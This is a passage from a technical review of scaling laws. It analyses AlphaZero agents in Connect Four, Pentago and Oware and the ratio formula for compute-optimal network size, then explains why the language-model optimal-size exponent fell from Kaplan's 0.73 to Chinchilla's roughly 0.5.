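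Every agent used 300 search simulations per move and trained for up to 10,000 optimization steps. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run with six random seeds, then matched agents of different sizes and amounts of training against one another. They used the program BayesElo to calculate ratings from the results for 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

They took most settings unchanged from the AlphaZero example in OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source library of games and learning algorithms. They made two exceptions:

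- **Temperature drop.** Early in each training game, an agent picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts in the search. After a set number of turns it always plays the most visited move. Neumann and Gros set this number to 15 for Connect Four and 5 for Pentago, because it strongly affected how much agents learned in 10,000 steps.
- **Reuse of positions.** Each position stayed available for training for 10 steps instead of 3, which made training faster.

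Neumann and Gros used the default settings, so they could not tune them toward a clean result. But one set of defaults may suit some network sizes better than others, which would change the slopes of the curves. They warn that tuning could change the exponents.

The rated games also needed some randomness, since two agents that always chose their top move would play the same game every time. Neumann and Gros used a temperature of 0.25, which makes the probability of a move proportional to the fourth power of its visit count. A move with twice as many visits is then 16 times as likely to be played. At most about 5 percent of games were repeats. A much higher temperature would have shrunk the Elo differences between agents.

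### The parameter exponent

To measure α_N, Neumann and Gros compared agents that had completed all 10,000 steps. In both games, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count and then flattened. The slopes of the linear parts give α_N = 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago.

Neumann and Gros matched the agents against the strongest reference players they had, to rule out that the flattening came from large networks failing to learn. For Connect Four, this was a solver, which calculates perfect moves. The networks beyond the bend were within 10 Elo of the solver, so it would score at most about 51.4 percent against them.

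No comparable solver was available for the whole of Pentago, so the reference player was the best trained agent with ten times as many search simulations. For the first 17 moves, it chose only among optimal moves, which it looked up in a four-terabyte database. The largest Pentago networks came close to the reference player's level.

Neumann and Gros excluded the networks beyond the bend from both fits, since including them would have lowered α_N and so raised the predicted a. The same procedure would be harder in chess or Go, where no program can show how far an agent is from perfect play.

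Training length is a more serious difficulty. Elo rose with the logarithm of size even early in training, but the slope was lower then and kept increasing through the 10,000 steps. The increase slowed, and Neumann and Gros concluded that the exponent was approaching a limit, but they gave no error range for it. If the limit were 5 percent above the measured 0.88, the predicted a for Connect Four would be about 0.03 too high. By the tolerances derived from Kaplan and colleagues' learning curves, an error that small would hardly matter even after a millionfold increase in compute. There is still reason for caution, because the 2,000-step runs had also seemed long enough.

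α_N also depends on giving every agent the same number of search simulations. A larger network takes more arithmetic per simulation, so it also uses more compute per move. Neumann and Gros ran a separate test in which all Connect Four agents had the same compute per move, which gave the smallest networks up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Larger networks still did better up to a point, but the exponent was much smaller. The value of 0.88 therefore applies to agents with equal search, and not to agents with equal thinking time.

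### The compute exponent

Neumann and Gros calculated self-play compute as

C = S·T·F·D

T is the number of search simulations per move, and F is the compute for one forward pass. The number of positions is S·D, where S is the number of optimization steps and D is the number of new positions the agent generates before each step. D is about 6,500 with the paper's settings. For the widest Connect Four network, a forward pass takes about 460,000 operations, and the full 10,000 steps take about 9 × 10^15 FLOPs.

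Neumann and Gros estimated that self-play needed about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass, so leaving out the compute for adjusting the weights makes little difference. They also set T to its maximum of 300 throughout. The actual value is lower only near the end of a game, when the search has already explored every possible continuation.

Neumann and Gros call the compute-optimal frontier the Pareto front, meaning the upper edge of all the training curves of Elo against compute. In both games the front rose in a straight line, by about 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play. This gives α_C = 0.55 for both games. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute should score about 59 percent if both agents are the best size for their compute.

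The front is the upper edge of the training curves, so it tends to pick out lucky runs. This raises the front, and it also makes the slope wrong if luck adds more Elo points at some budgets than at others. Neumann and Gros therefore averaged the curves of the six seeds for each network size and fitted the front again. The exponents changed only slightly, so the result also applies to someone who trains a single agent.

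Neither Jones nor Neumann and Gros held back the results from their largest compute budgets to test whether a line fitted to the smaller budgets would predict them. Zheng and colleagues make this criticism of earlier reinforcement learning work in general. The straight fronts show that a power law describes the agents that were trained, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

### Do the ratings measure strength?

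Elo ratings come from games within a pool of players. If all the players have learned similar strategies, their ratings may poorly predict how they would do against other opponents. This is an obvious concern for AlphaZero agents trained with the same method and settings.

Neumann and Gros checked this for Connect Four by playing the agents against outside opponents. The perfect solver alone was not enough, because the weakest agent was almost 1,200 Elo below it and would win about one game in a thousand. Several agents never won, which left them with a rating of minus infinity. So they also used a series of weakened solvers. The solver scores each legal move by how quickly it leads to a forced win or loss, and a weakened version picks moves at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. Varying how much more likely those moves were produced players at every level from random to perfect.

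They then rated the AlphaZero agents using only games that involved a solver. The size exponent, α_N, was almost identical to the original. The ratings of small agents were somewhat more scattered, perhaps because the solvers all share one style of play, which introduces its own bias. The close match between the exponents strongly supports α_N in Connect Four, but the check did not cover α_C or Pentago.

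The Elo formula is also an assumption, since it fixes how expected scores depend on rating differences. Neumann and Gros had tested this assumption on their earlier agents with PolyRank, a method that estimates the relationship from game results. Ratings still rose almost linearly with the logarithm of network size, but flattened slightly for the larger networks, most visibly in Connect Four.

Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that the size exponent for Connect Four agents was smaller when the rated games were played at higher temperatures. This is partly because very random play hides differences in skill. But the exponent also changed below a temperature of 0.5, where the probability of choosing an optimal move stayed constant. They attribute this change to agents meeting a wider range of positions at higher temperatures, whereas at low temperatures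 they keep returning to a few popular lines of play.

The value 0.88 therefore depends partly on how the matches were played. This doesn't necessarily affect the ratio formula. If a change in temperature scales all Elo differences by the same factor, α_N and α_C change together and their ratio stays the same. The temperature experiments covered only the size exponent, so it is unknown whether this happens.

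### Why test loss does not work

Test loss would avoid the problems of rating players and make the agents directly comparable with language models. In their Connect Four test, Neumann and Gros used positions reached by random moves, and a solver labeled each one with its true result and best moves.

Neither part of the loss followed a power law. The error in the value changed very little with network size, falling at first and then rising. The error in the move probabilities fell, but only within a narrow range far from the minimum. The smaller networks did worse than a rule that gives every legal move the same probability, even though their playing strength grew steadily with size.

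The choice of positions explains at least some of this. Random moves lead to many positions that a competent player would never reach, and agents have no reason to learn them. When Neumann and Gros later used positions from the agents' own games, larger networks had clearly lower value errors against the solver's labels. The errors were also lower on common positions than on rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and take a solver much longer.

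Loss on a better test set therefore tracks playing strength more closely, but a better test set does not provide a formula for converting one into the other. Neumann and Gros say that no complete theory yet connects the distribution of positions to how Elo scales. The exponents for AlphaZero agents still have to be measured from game results.

### The gap between Hex and the other games

Exponents of 1.3 and 0.55 describe very different returns on compute. Hex agents gained more from a tenfold increase than the 400 Elo that Liu and colleagues derive for keeping the best of many independent attempts, and Connect Four and Pentago agents gained little more than half of it. Neumann and Gros noted the gap and said that its cause was unclear. The experiments differed in many ways at once:

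| | Jones | Neumann and Gros |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Hex, 3×3 to 9×9 | Connect Four and Pentago |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 8 | Same number in every network |
| Neurons per layer | 1 to 1,024 | 4 to 256 |
| Search per move | 64 | 300 |
| Exploration constant in the search | 1/16 | 2 |
| Positions per training batch | About 32,000 | 1,024 |
| Elo per tenfold compute | About 500 | 220 |
| α_C | About 1.3 | 0.55 |

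Neumann and Gros suggested two explanations, the type of game and the shape of the networks. The size of the game is probably not the reason, because the slope was the same on every Hex board, and Connect Four and Pentago have the same α_C despite a fortyfold difference in the maximum number of moves available on a turn. Another feature of Hex could matter, such as the fact that it cannot end in a draw, while the other two games can. Draws pull average scores toward one half, which would make Elo differences smaller.

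Network shape is another plausible explanation. Jones could pick the best combination of depth and width at each compute budget. If deeper networks help mainly at larger budgets, a frontier that includes them rises faster than one from networks of fixed depth. The early Connect Four runs with an extra layer had a higher size exponent, 0.43 against 0.35, but they also trained for twice as long, so they don't show whether depth caused the difference.

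Different training settings are a third possible explanation for the gap. Neumann and Gros list the amount of search, the frequency of optimization steps and how often the self-play network is updated as the settings most likely to affect the exponents. The amount of search differed almost fivefold between the two studies. The rating method seems to matter too little to explain the gap, since Jones's two methods gave 500 and 600 Elo, both more than twice 220.

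The gap's effect on the ratio formula depends more on its cause than on its size. Draws or random moves in the rated games could rescale α_C and α_N by the same factor, leaving the predicted a unchanged. Depth and training settings affect how well agents of different sizes learn, so they could change one exponent more than the other.

Exponents from different experiments cannot be mixed. Dividing the Hex value of 1.3 by the 0.88 from Connect Four gives a = 1.5, but a has to be below 1 in Hex. To meet that limit, α_N in Hex would have to be greater than 1.3. Fully trained Hex agents would then gain more than 520 Elo for every tenfold increase in parameters, compared with about 350 in Connect Four and Pentago.

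## 2022–2023: the predicted network size compared with trained agents

The ratio formula gives 0.55/0.88 for Connect Four, which Neumann and Gros report as 0.62, and 0.55/0.87, or 0.63, for Pentago. With ten times the compute, the best network should therefore have about four times as many parameters and learn from about 2.4 times as many positions.

Neumann and Gros checked this slope against agents they had already trained. For each game, they plotted the parameter counts of the agents on the Pareto front against their compute, on logarithmic axes, and drew a line with the predicted slope through the points. They fitted only the constant C_0, which sets the height of the line. The sizes in both games followed the line, and Neumann and Gros concluded that the predicted exponent fits the data "remarkably well".

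### How much the fit shows

The prediction could have failed, because neither exponent is calculated from the sizes of the frontier agents. α_N comes from the ratings of finished agents and α_C from the ratings of frontier agents. If the frontier agents' sizes had barely grown with compute, or had grown in direct proportion to it, the predicted line would not have fit them.

It is harder to say how close the agreement is, because Neumann and Gros did not report a second line with a free slope, which would have given a measured a to compare with the predicted one, and they gave no error range for the prediction. An error of 0.05 in either exponent corresponds to 20 Elo per tenfold increase in resources. That is small next to the 90 Elo difference between the two slopes Jones obtained for Hex by changing the opponents. Yet the correct ratio for Connect Four would be 0.54 if α_C were 0.05 too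 high and α_N 0.05 too low, and 0.72 if the errors were reversed.

Readers probably can't tell these values apart by eye from the plotted points. The Connect Four networks had between about 600 and 230,000 parameters, and the predicted slope implies that the compute budgets for which these sizes are best span about four orders of magnitude. Lines with slopes of 0.54 and 0.72 that cross the predicted line in the middle of that range would differ from it by factors of 1.5 and 1.6 at the ends. Doubling the width of a network changes its parameter count by more than that, multiplying it by 2.1 at the narrow end and by 3.5 at the wide end. The frontier can only contain sizes that Neumann and Gros trained, so its points move in steps, and the slope of a line through them can be somewhat off before the error is visible. Slopes of 0.3 or 1 would be visibly wrong, because those lines would differ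 from the predicted one by a factor of more than four at the ends.

The prediction and the sizes used to test it also come from the same training runs. The ratings of the frontier agents determine α_C, the sizes of those agents are compared with the predicted line, and α_N comes from the last stage of the same runs. One run that happened to learn quickly can raise the frontier and add its own network size to the plot. Default settings that suit small networks better than large ones could also distort all three exponents while leaving them consistent with each other. The fit is therefore evidence that the formula describes agents trained with these settings, but weaker evidence that the plotted sizes are the best possible for the same compute.

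One known error has a clear direction: α_N had not quite converged, so the predicted exponent is probably slightly too high.

### Why constant exponents are not enough

Neumann and Gros derive the formula by combining two power laws. The strength of fully trained agents grows as N^α_N, and the strength of agents of the best size for their compute grows as C^α_C. When compute is unlimited, an agent of the best size is also fully trained, so both laws describe the same agent, and equating them gives the ratio α_C/α_N. They extend the result to every network size and compute budget "since the exponents are constants".

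That step also requires the constant-fraction condition, under which frontier agents reach the same fraction of their converged strength at every budget. Suppose instead that the true value of a is 0.5, converged strength grows as N^0.88, and the fraction increases as C^0.11. Frontier strength then grows as C^(0.5 × 0.88 + 0.11), or C^0.55. Every exponent is constant, and both performance exponents equal the ones measured for Connect Four, but their ratio, 0.55/0.88, gives 0.625 instead of 0.5.

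If both power laws continued without end, the ratio could be too low but never too high, because an agent can't exceed its converged strength and the fraction of that strength it reaches can't grow forever. In the example, the fraction would grow by a factor of 2.75 over four orders of magnitude of compute, perhaps from 0.25 to 0.69, and would reach 1 after another one and a half. Experiments cover only a few orders of magnitude, though, and over such a range the ratio can be wrong in either direction.

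A drift as large as the one in the example should be easy to detect, because the gap between frontier agents and finished agents would shrink by 44 Elo with every tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros had suitable data, since they plotted the average Connect Four training curves relative to the point where each one reaches the frontier. They used the plot to show that agents improve significantly after that point, so the best use of a fixed budget is to stop training long before convergence. The formula requires this remaining improvement to be the same for small and large networks, but they did not report whether it was.

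### What a simple learning curve would predict

A stronger assumption gives specific numbers to look for. Suppose that the inverse of playing strength is the sum of a size term and a data term, as the loss above its floor was in the simplest language-model case:

1/γ = A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

Neumann and Gros did not fit this equation. The values below are calculated from their two exponents for Connect Four, and they are valid only to the extent that the assumption holds.

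The data exponent follows from the rule that reciprocals add:

1/α_D = 1/0.55 − 1/0.88 = 0.68, so α_D ≈ 1.47

A network so large that its size no longer mattered would gain almost 590 Elo from ten times as many positions. That is a steep return compared with the one for simulated humanoid football agents, for which Neumann and Gros inferred a data exponent of only about 0.5 from published ratings. However, football is a very different task, and those ratings were not collected to measure α_D.

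The sum also fixes the stopping point. On the frontier, the data term is α_N/α_D, or 0.6, times the size term, so inverse strength is 1.6 times its converged value. In Elo the gap is

400 log10(1.6) ≈ 82

at every network size. A frontier agent should score about 38 percent against a fully trained version of itself. Doubling its training would recover 48 of the 82 points, and training it ten times as long would recover 78. For Pentago, the same calculation puts the stopping point about 80 Elo below convergence.

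The amount of data should grow as N^0.6, so a network with ten times the parameters should train on about four times as many positions before it reaches the frontier.

Both predictions match the direction of the published results. Connect Four agents kept improving significantly after passing the frontier, and Neumann and Gros found that larger networks needed more data to reach it. They did not report a typical gap in Elo or an exponent for the growth in data, so the predicted values of 82 and 0.6 remain untested.

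The growth of data with network size shows only that a is below 1. Compute is proportional to size times data, so data on the frontier has to grow as N^((1−a)/a), whatever shape the learning curves have. A fitted exponent for this growth would have been more useful, because it converts directly into a measured value of a. An exponent of 0.86 would give an a of 0.54, and an exponent of 0.38 would give 0.72.

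It is also consistent with another of their findings, that larger networks always played better than smaller ones given the same number of positions, and so used data more efficiently. At equal data, the larger network is stronger because the size term in its sum is smaller, but it has also used more compute. Its best stopping point comes later because reducing the data term matters more when the size term is already small.

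The sum predicts the effect of training length less accurately. If agents of all sizes train on the same limited number of positions, it predicts a bent curve. The smallest networks should already follow the full slope of 0.88, because their size limits them, while the largest should gain almost nothing from being larger. Neumann and Gros instead observed straight lines at every stage of training, with a slope that started low and increased, so real learning curves must differ from the simple sum. The gap of 82 Elo is therefore only a rough guide, because it depends on the sum being accurate, but the link between data growth and a is unaffected.

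With that reservation, the equation also gives an idea of how much choosing the right size matters. At a fixed compute budget, a network half the best size would lose 44 Elo and one twice the best size would lose 55, whereas a tenfold increase in compute adds 220. Chance differences of 50 Elo between runs could therefore shift the apparent best size by a factor of two, which is another reason to treat each point's position on the size plot as approximate.

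### Oware and the failure of large networks

Neumann and Gros repeated the analysis for Oware, the seed-capturing game from their earlier study. An Oware player chooses from at most six moves, but games last about 100 turns on average and have no fixed limit. The network receives the board as 14 whole numbers that count the seeds, while in Connect Four and Pentago it receives only zeros and ones.

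The exponents for Oware were α_N = 0.75 and α_C = 0.37, which give a ratio of 0.49. Neumann and Gros correctly say in the text that this is smaller than the ratios for the other two games, 0.62 and 0.63, but it is mistakenly described as larger in the caption of the table that compares the three games.

Neither exponent is reliable. Elo rose with the logarithm of size for small and medium-sized networks but fell for the largest ones. A large network can represent every strategy that a smaller one can, so the largest agents had failed to learn what their size allowed. None of them reached the Pareto front, so the front at high compute consisted of smaller networks, which probably made α_C too low. α_N was also too low, since it was still clearly increasing when training stopped. These errors push the ratio in opposite directions. It would be 0.73 if only α_C were wrong and its true value were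 0.55, as in the other two games, and 0.42 if only α_N were wrong and its true value were 0.88.

Oware does not test the formula, because Neumann and Gros did not compare the predicted slope with the sizes of Oware agents on the front. Instead, they drew the Oware line over the points from Connect Four and Pentago and found that it did not fit well. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing a rival slope, and it suggests that the points can be used to distinguish a slope of 0.49 from one of 0.62. The evidence is limited because the poor fit could come from the line's height as well as its slope.

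In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the large networks failed because of the whole-number inputs. They had seen the same failure in a toy problem with inputs other than zeros and ones, and had fixed it there by adding a test from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the current one and used it for self-play only if it played better. OpenSpiel's code did not include this test, and Neumann and Gros did not report trying it on Oware.

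Two years later, Neumann and Gros offered a different explanation, based on how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces to the board. The number of possible positions grows with every turn, so the positions that agents see most often are openings. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so the number of possible positions shrinks toward the end. Two kings on a checkers board, for example, can be arranged in only 992 ways. Many games pass through the same endings, so some late positions become as common in the training data as openings.

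The agents generally learned the most frequent positions first. In Oware, the 100 or so most common positions were all openings, but from about the 160th onward, more than 80 percent were endings. Small networks predicted the results of openings well but those of endings badly, and as networks grew, they got better at endings and worse at openings. The gain in endings is worth less than the loss in openings, because a tree search can usually find the right move in an ending even without good guidance, while a mistake in the opening can decide the game.

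The largest network's errors on openings fell during training and later rose, so it lost something it had learned. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the expected result of an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of a late position is almost fixed. Learning from changing targets can leave some neurons permanently inactive, which reduces how much the network can store. A large network that already predicts thousands of endings correctly might then remain in that state instead of relearning the openings.

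This account fits the loss measurements but is still a hypothesis. Removing late turns from the training data did not solve the problem, and the change from openings to endings is harder to see in checkers, where large networks failed in the same way. The 2022 explanation may also be partly right. A test that accepts only stronger networks would stop an agent that had forgotten its openings from producing the next round of training games.

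Neumann and Gros obtained Oware agents with higher ratings by using different training settings, so perfect play did not cause the break in the trend. The size at which the trend breaks therefore depends on the training method as well as on the game. In their first study of these games, Neumann and Gros had warned that the trend would eventually break for large networks unless the learning settings changed with size.

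According to the forum post *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, earlier reinforcement learning agents did not reliably improve as their networks grew, unlike language models and image classifiers. When larger networks finish training weaker than smaller ones, converged strength no longer follows a rising power law, so the ratio formula has no α_N to divide by.

### Were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero too small?

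Neumann and Gros also extended the line from Connect Four and Pentago to the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, which learned only Go, and for AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi. Both networks were far below the line. If the law applied to them, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same training time.

In the section containing this argument, Neumann and Gros make the claim conditional. Go, chess and shogi have larger boards, different rules and different ways to win, and DeepMind used residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, instead of fully connected ones. Neumann and Gros leave to future work whether such agents follow a similar trend. In the abstract, they omit the condition and state that leading game-playing models are "significantly smaller than their optimal size".

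The documentation page OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero* describes the training code as an illustrative re-implementation that can handle games like Connect Four but is not designed to reach superhuman strength in Go or chess, so a trend measured with it may not continue in DeepMind's own system. But the failure seen in Oware seems less likely in Go and chess. Neumann and Gros point out that a game of Go usually ends with many pieces on the board, and that checkmate can happen while a chessboard is still fairly full, so neither game converges on a small set of endings.

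The predicted network size is very sensitive to the slope. The extrapolation covers roughly ten orders of magnitude in compute from the smallest agents, so using 0.49 instead of 0.62 makes the recommended network about 20 times smaller. Neumann and Gros also drew the 0.49 line and found that both DeepMind networks were still undersized, though much less so. The table is based on the assumptions that all the lines meet at the smallest agents and that the trained network is 100 times smaller than an exponent of 0.62 predicts.

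| Optimal-size exponent | Basis | Implied shortfall in size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Connect Four, with α_C raised and α_N lowered by 0.05 | 1,000 times |
| 0.62 | Connect Four as measured | 100 times |
| 0.54 | Connect Four, with α_C lowered and α_N raised by 0.05 | 16 times |
| 0.49 | Oware as measured | 5 times |
| 0.42 | Exponent at which the shortfall disappears | None |

Errors of 0.05 in the measured exponents can therefore change the answer from 16 times to 1,000 times. Neumann and Gros write that their exponents matter mainly as evidence for power laws, not for the reported values, but an extrapolation this long depends entirely on those values.

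It also requires an estimate of DeepMind's compute that counts self-play, as the plot's horizontal axis does. Neumann and Gros took theirs from two published surveys of training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, lists 1.1 × 10^20 FLOPs for AlphaZero, spread over 5,064 processors. That is about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs per processor, only two or three times what a single run of the widest Connect Four network used. Epoch AI's figure probably leaves out most of the self-play, which would make it misleading on this plot. At a slope of 0.62, a hundredfold difference in estimated compute changes the recommended size by a factor of 17.

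Measuring size by parameter count may matter even more. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every point of the board, 361 times per position for Go and 64 times for chess. A mostly convolutional Go network therefore does roughly 361 times as much arithmetic per position as a fully connected network with the same number of parameters. If size meant arithmetic per position, AlphaGo Zero's network would be about 361 times larger relative to the small agents, and a hundredfold shortfall from the predicted size would become a 3.6-fold excess. Experiments with fully connected networks can't show which measure carries over to convolutional ones. Even the direction of the error is uncertain until someone trains convolutional agents of different sizes on the same game.

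Neumann and Gros point out that the training curves of both DeepMind systems have long tails with little improvement, as one would expect from networks trained far past their best stopping point. In a model that adds a size term and a data term, with the Connect Four exponents, a network 100 times too small would come within 1 Elo of its final strength after less than 2 percent of its training, and one ten times too small would come within 10 Elo after about 12 percent.

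AlphaZero's progress in chess was much slower than that. Silver and colleagues report that it first outperformed Stockfish, the program they used for comparison, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The long tails may still mean that the networks were somewhat undersized. But a hundredfold shortfall, the Connect Four exponents and this form of learning curve can't all be right for chess. If they were, the same equation would also predict a gain of about 620 Elo from using the right network size at the same budget. With the Oware exponents and a fivefold shortfall, it would predict a gain of about 100 Elo.

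Even a correct prediction would apply only to the training budget, not to the compute used to choose each move. With the same compute per move, a network that needs 100 times as much arithmetic per position allows one hundredth as many search simulations. In the Connect Four test with equal compute per move, larger networks stopped helping at a smaller size when less compute was allowed. Neumann and Gros mention the compute needed per move as a reason to prefer a smaller network when an agent must move within a time limit.

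## 2022–2026: why the language-model exponent fell from 0.73 to about 0.5

Two years after Kaplan and colleagues estimated the optimal-size exponent for language models at 0.73, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5. They measured it directly in two ways and also calculated it using a method equivalent to the ratio formula, so their experiments also test the formula.

### Two measured exponents and one computed

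For the first measurement, Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 values of compute C, they used the training curves to find the run with the lowest loss and recorded its network size. These sizes grew as C^0.50. The second measurement used isoFLOP profiles at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and the lowest points of the fitted parabolas gave an exponent of 0.49.

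"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) fitted the final losses of all its runs with the sum of a constant floor, a model-size term and a data term. The fit gave α_N = 0.339 and α_D = 0.285. Since 1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D, α_C is 0.155, and the predicted exponent for compute-optimal model size is α_C/α_N = 0.155/0.339 ≈ 0.46.

Although their exponents differ only slightly, 0.46 against 0.50, the fits give quite different estimates at large budgets. For the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, the optimal size was 67 billion parameters based on the training curves and 40 billion based on the fitted formula. For a network of a trillion parameters, the optimal amount of training data was 21 trillion tokens based on the training curves and 94 trillion based on the formula.

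Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, where it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. In a smaller comparison at 10^21 FLOPs, a network of 2.8 billion parameters beat one of 4.7 billion, roughly the optimal size under Kaplan and colleagues' trend. Both results are evidence against the older trend, but they can't distinguish an exponent of 0.46 from one of 0.50, because nobody trained a 40-billion-parameter network on Gopher's budget.

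### Refitting the loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the lower computed value to a slight bend in the frontier at high compute, where their fit gave the runs more weight. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a simpler cause. DeepMind never released the raw isoFLOP results, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so Besiroglu's team recovered 245 runs from a published scatter plot. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the point's color, to within about 0.01. They dropped five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

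| | α_N | α_D | α_C | Computed a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 0.46 |
| Refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 0.51 |

The new exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, so it agrees with both direct measurements. α_N stayed nearly the same. The exponent fell almost entirely because α_D changed, which in turn changed α_C.

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step until further steps bring too little improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the improvements small enough to stop the program early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Stopping early also explains why they reported an implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate would have required about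 600,000 training runs.

The published constants had a second flaw, coarse rounding, which mattered less for a. Rounding α_D from 0.285 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens, so the formula predicts losses badly, but it lowers the computed a by only 0.005.

The computed and measured exponents therefore disagreed because of a fitting error, not because the constant-fraction condition failed. The corrected calculation is still sensitive to outliers. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept the five outliers among the 245 runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, they obtained exponents of 0.345 and 0.452. These give a = 0.57, although the same table lists 0.512. Keeping those five runs can thus shift the prediction by about as much as the original error did.

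Extrapolation widens the uncertainty further. At 10^26 FLOPs, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest compute-optimal network it allows is 3.2 times the size of the smallest.

### The learning-rate explanation

The refit brought the formula into line with Hoffmann and colleagues' measurements, but it did not explain why Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the loss at the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, spread over about 130 billion tokens, for all their runs. A network that stopped after 5 billion tokens still had a high learning rate, so its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule planned for that length. Hoffmann and colleagues argued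 that this made training on less data look worse than it was and contributed to the high exponent.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" showed that a mismatched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, and that planning for a run more than 25 percent too long is clearly harmful. It did not show that the mismatch changes the exponent, which depends on how the best model size shifts with compute. In later experiments, the mismatch had little effect on the exponent.

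### Leaving out the embeddings

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding weights from both model size and compute, and had studied many small networks, in which embeddings are a large share of the parameters.

If transformers keep the same ratio of width to depth, their embedding weights grow in proportion to width and their other weights grow as the cube of width. Writing N for the other weights, the total is

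N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted ω ≈ 47,500 to the networks in Hoffmann and colleagues' study. With that value, embeddings make up half the parameters of a network with 10 million non-embedding parameters, but only 3.5 percent of the parameters of one with 1.5 billion.

In the smallest networks, almost all the weights are embeddings, so the total grows only as N^(1/3). A loss term that falls as N_total^−α_N therefore falls only as N^(−α_N/3). Replacing α_N with α_N/3 in the formula gives

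a = α_D/(α_N/3 + α_D)

If α_N and α_D are equal, the exponent is 3/4 instead of 1/2. For very large networks, the embeddings become negligible and the exponent returns to 1/2. In between, the best size does not follow a power law, though a power law can fit it well over a limited range.

To imitate the older study, Pearce and Song used the loss formula to generate training curves for 20 networks with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. The compute-optimal size grew as C^0.78 with the refitted constants and as C^0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five real networks with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

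### The final layer, warmup and tuning

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues investigated why the exponent fell. They approximated Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, then changed one feature after another, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from the older study's raw exponent of 0.88, not the better-known 0.73, which includes the correction for batch size.

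| Set-up | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Final layer included in size and compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with training settings tuned to network size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest drop came from counting the final layer's compute. Looking up a token's embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the final layer multiplies the network's output by a matrix as large as the embedding table. This multiplication accounts for about 10 percent of the compute in the largest networks and about 90 percent in the smallest.

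Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, in every run. At small budgets, the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so small networks had to train on extra data to get past it. As a result, the best amount of data grew slowly with the budget, and most of the added compute went into network size. Porian and colleagues instead made the warmup proportional to network size.

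Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowers the loss but hardly changes which network size does best. It lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached about 0.5 without any decay. In Pearce and Song's small networks, changing from one decay schedule per size to six matched ones raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49.

For the last correction, Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one setting of the AdamW optimizer separately for each network size. With the older study's batch size of 524,000 tokens, the best small networks made only a few hundred weight updates. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the incomplete count, the exponent was 0.72, close to the published 0.73. This suggests that the count and the warmup together account for the gap between 0.73 and 0.5.

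Pearce and Song explained the same gap using only the difference in how parameters were counted. The two accounts differ partly because they cover different network sizes. Pearce and Song simulated networks with as few as 790 non-embedding parameters, where embeddings matter most, while the smallest networks in Porian and colleagues' experiments had 5 million parameters.

The use of training runs that had not converged can't explain the 2020 result, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives it as the reason. Networks on the compute-optimal frontier are never close to convergence, and Porian and colleagues obtained 0.50 from intermediate points of their runs as well.

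Their corrected value could also be biased, because they tuned the settings for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. They think a large effect is unlikely, since the untuned settings had already favored longer training in small networks. Their trend, extrapolated more than 20,000-fold in compute, predicts a size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. The two studies therefore agree, but Chinchilla's size was itself a prediction, not a measured optimum.

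The same errors probably affect the exponents that Henighan and colleagues measured for images, video and mathematics, which averaged 0.69. Porian and colleagues point out that those experiments had the same incomplete count and long warmup.

### Why the formula had agreed with the wrong exponent

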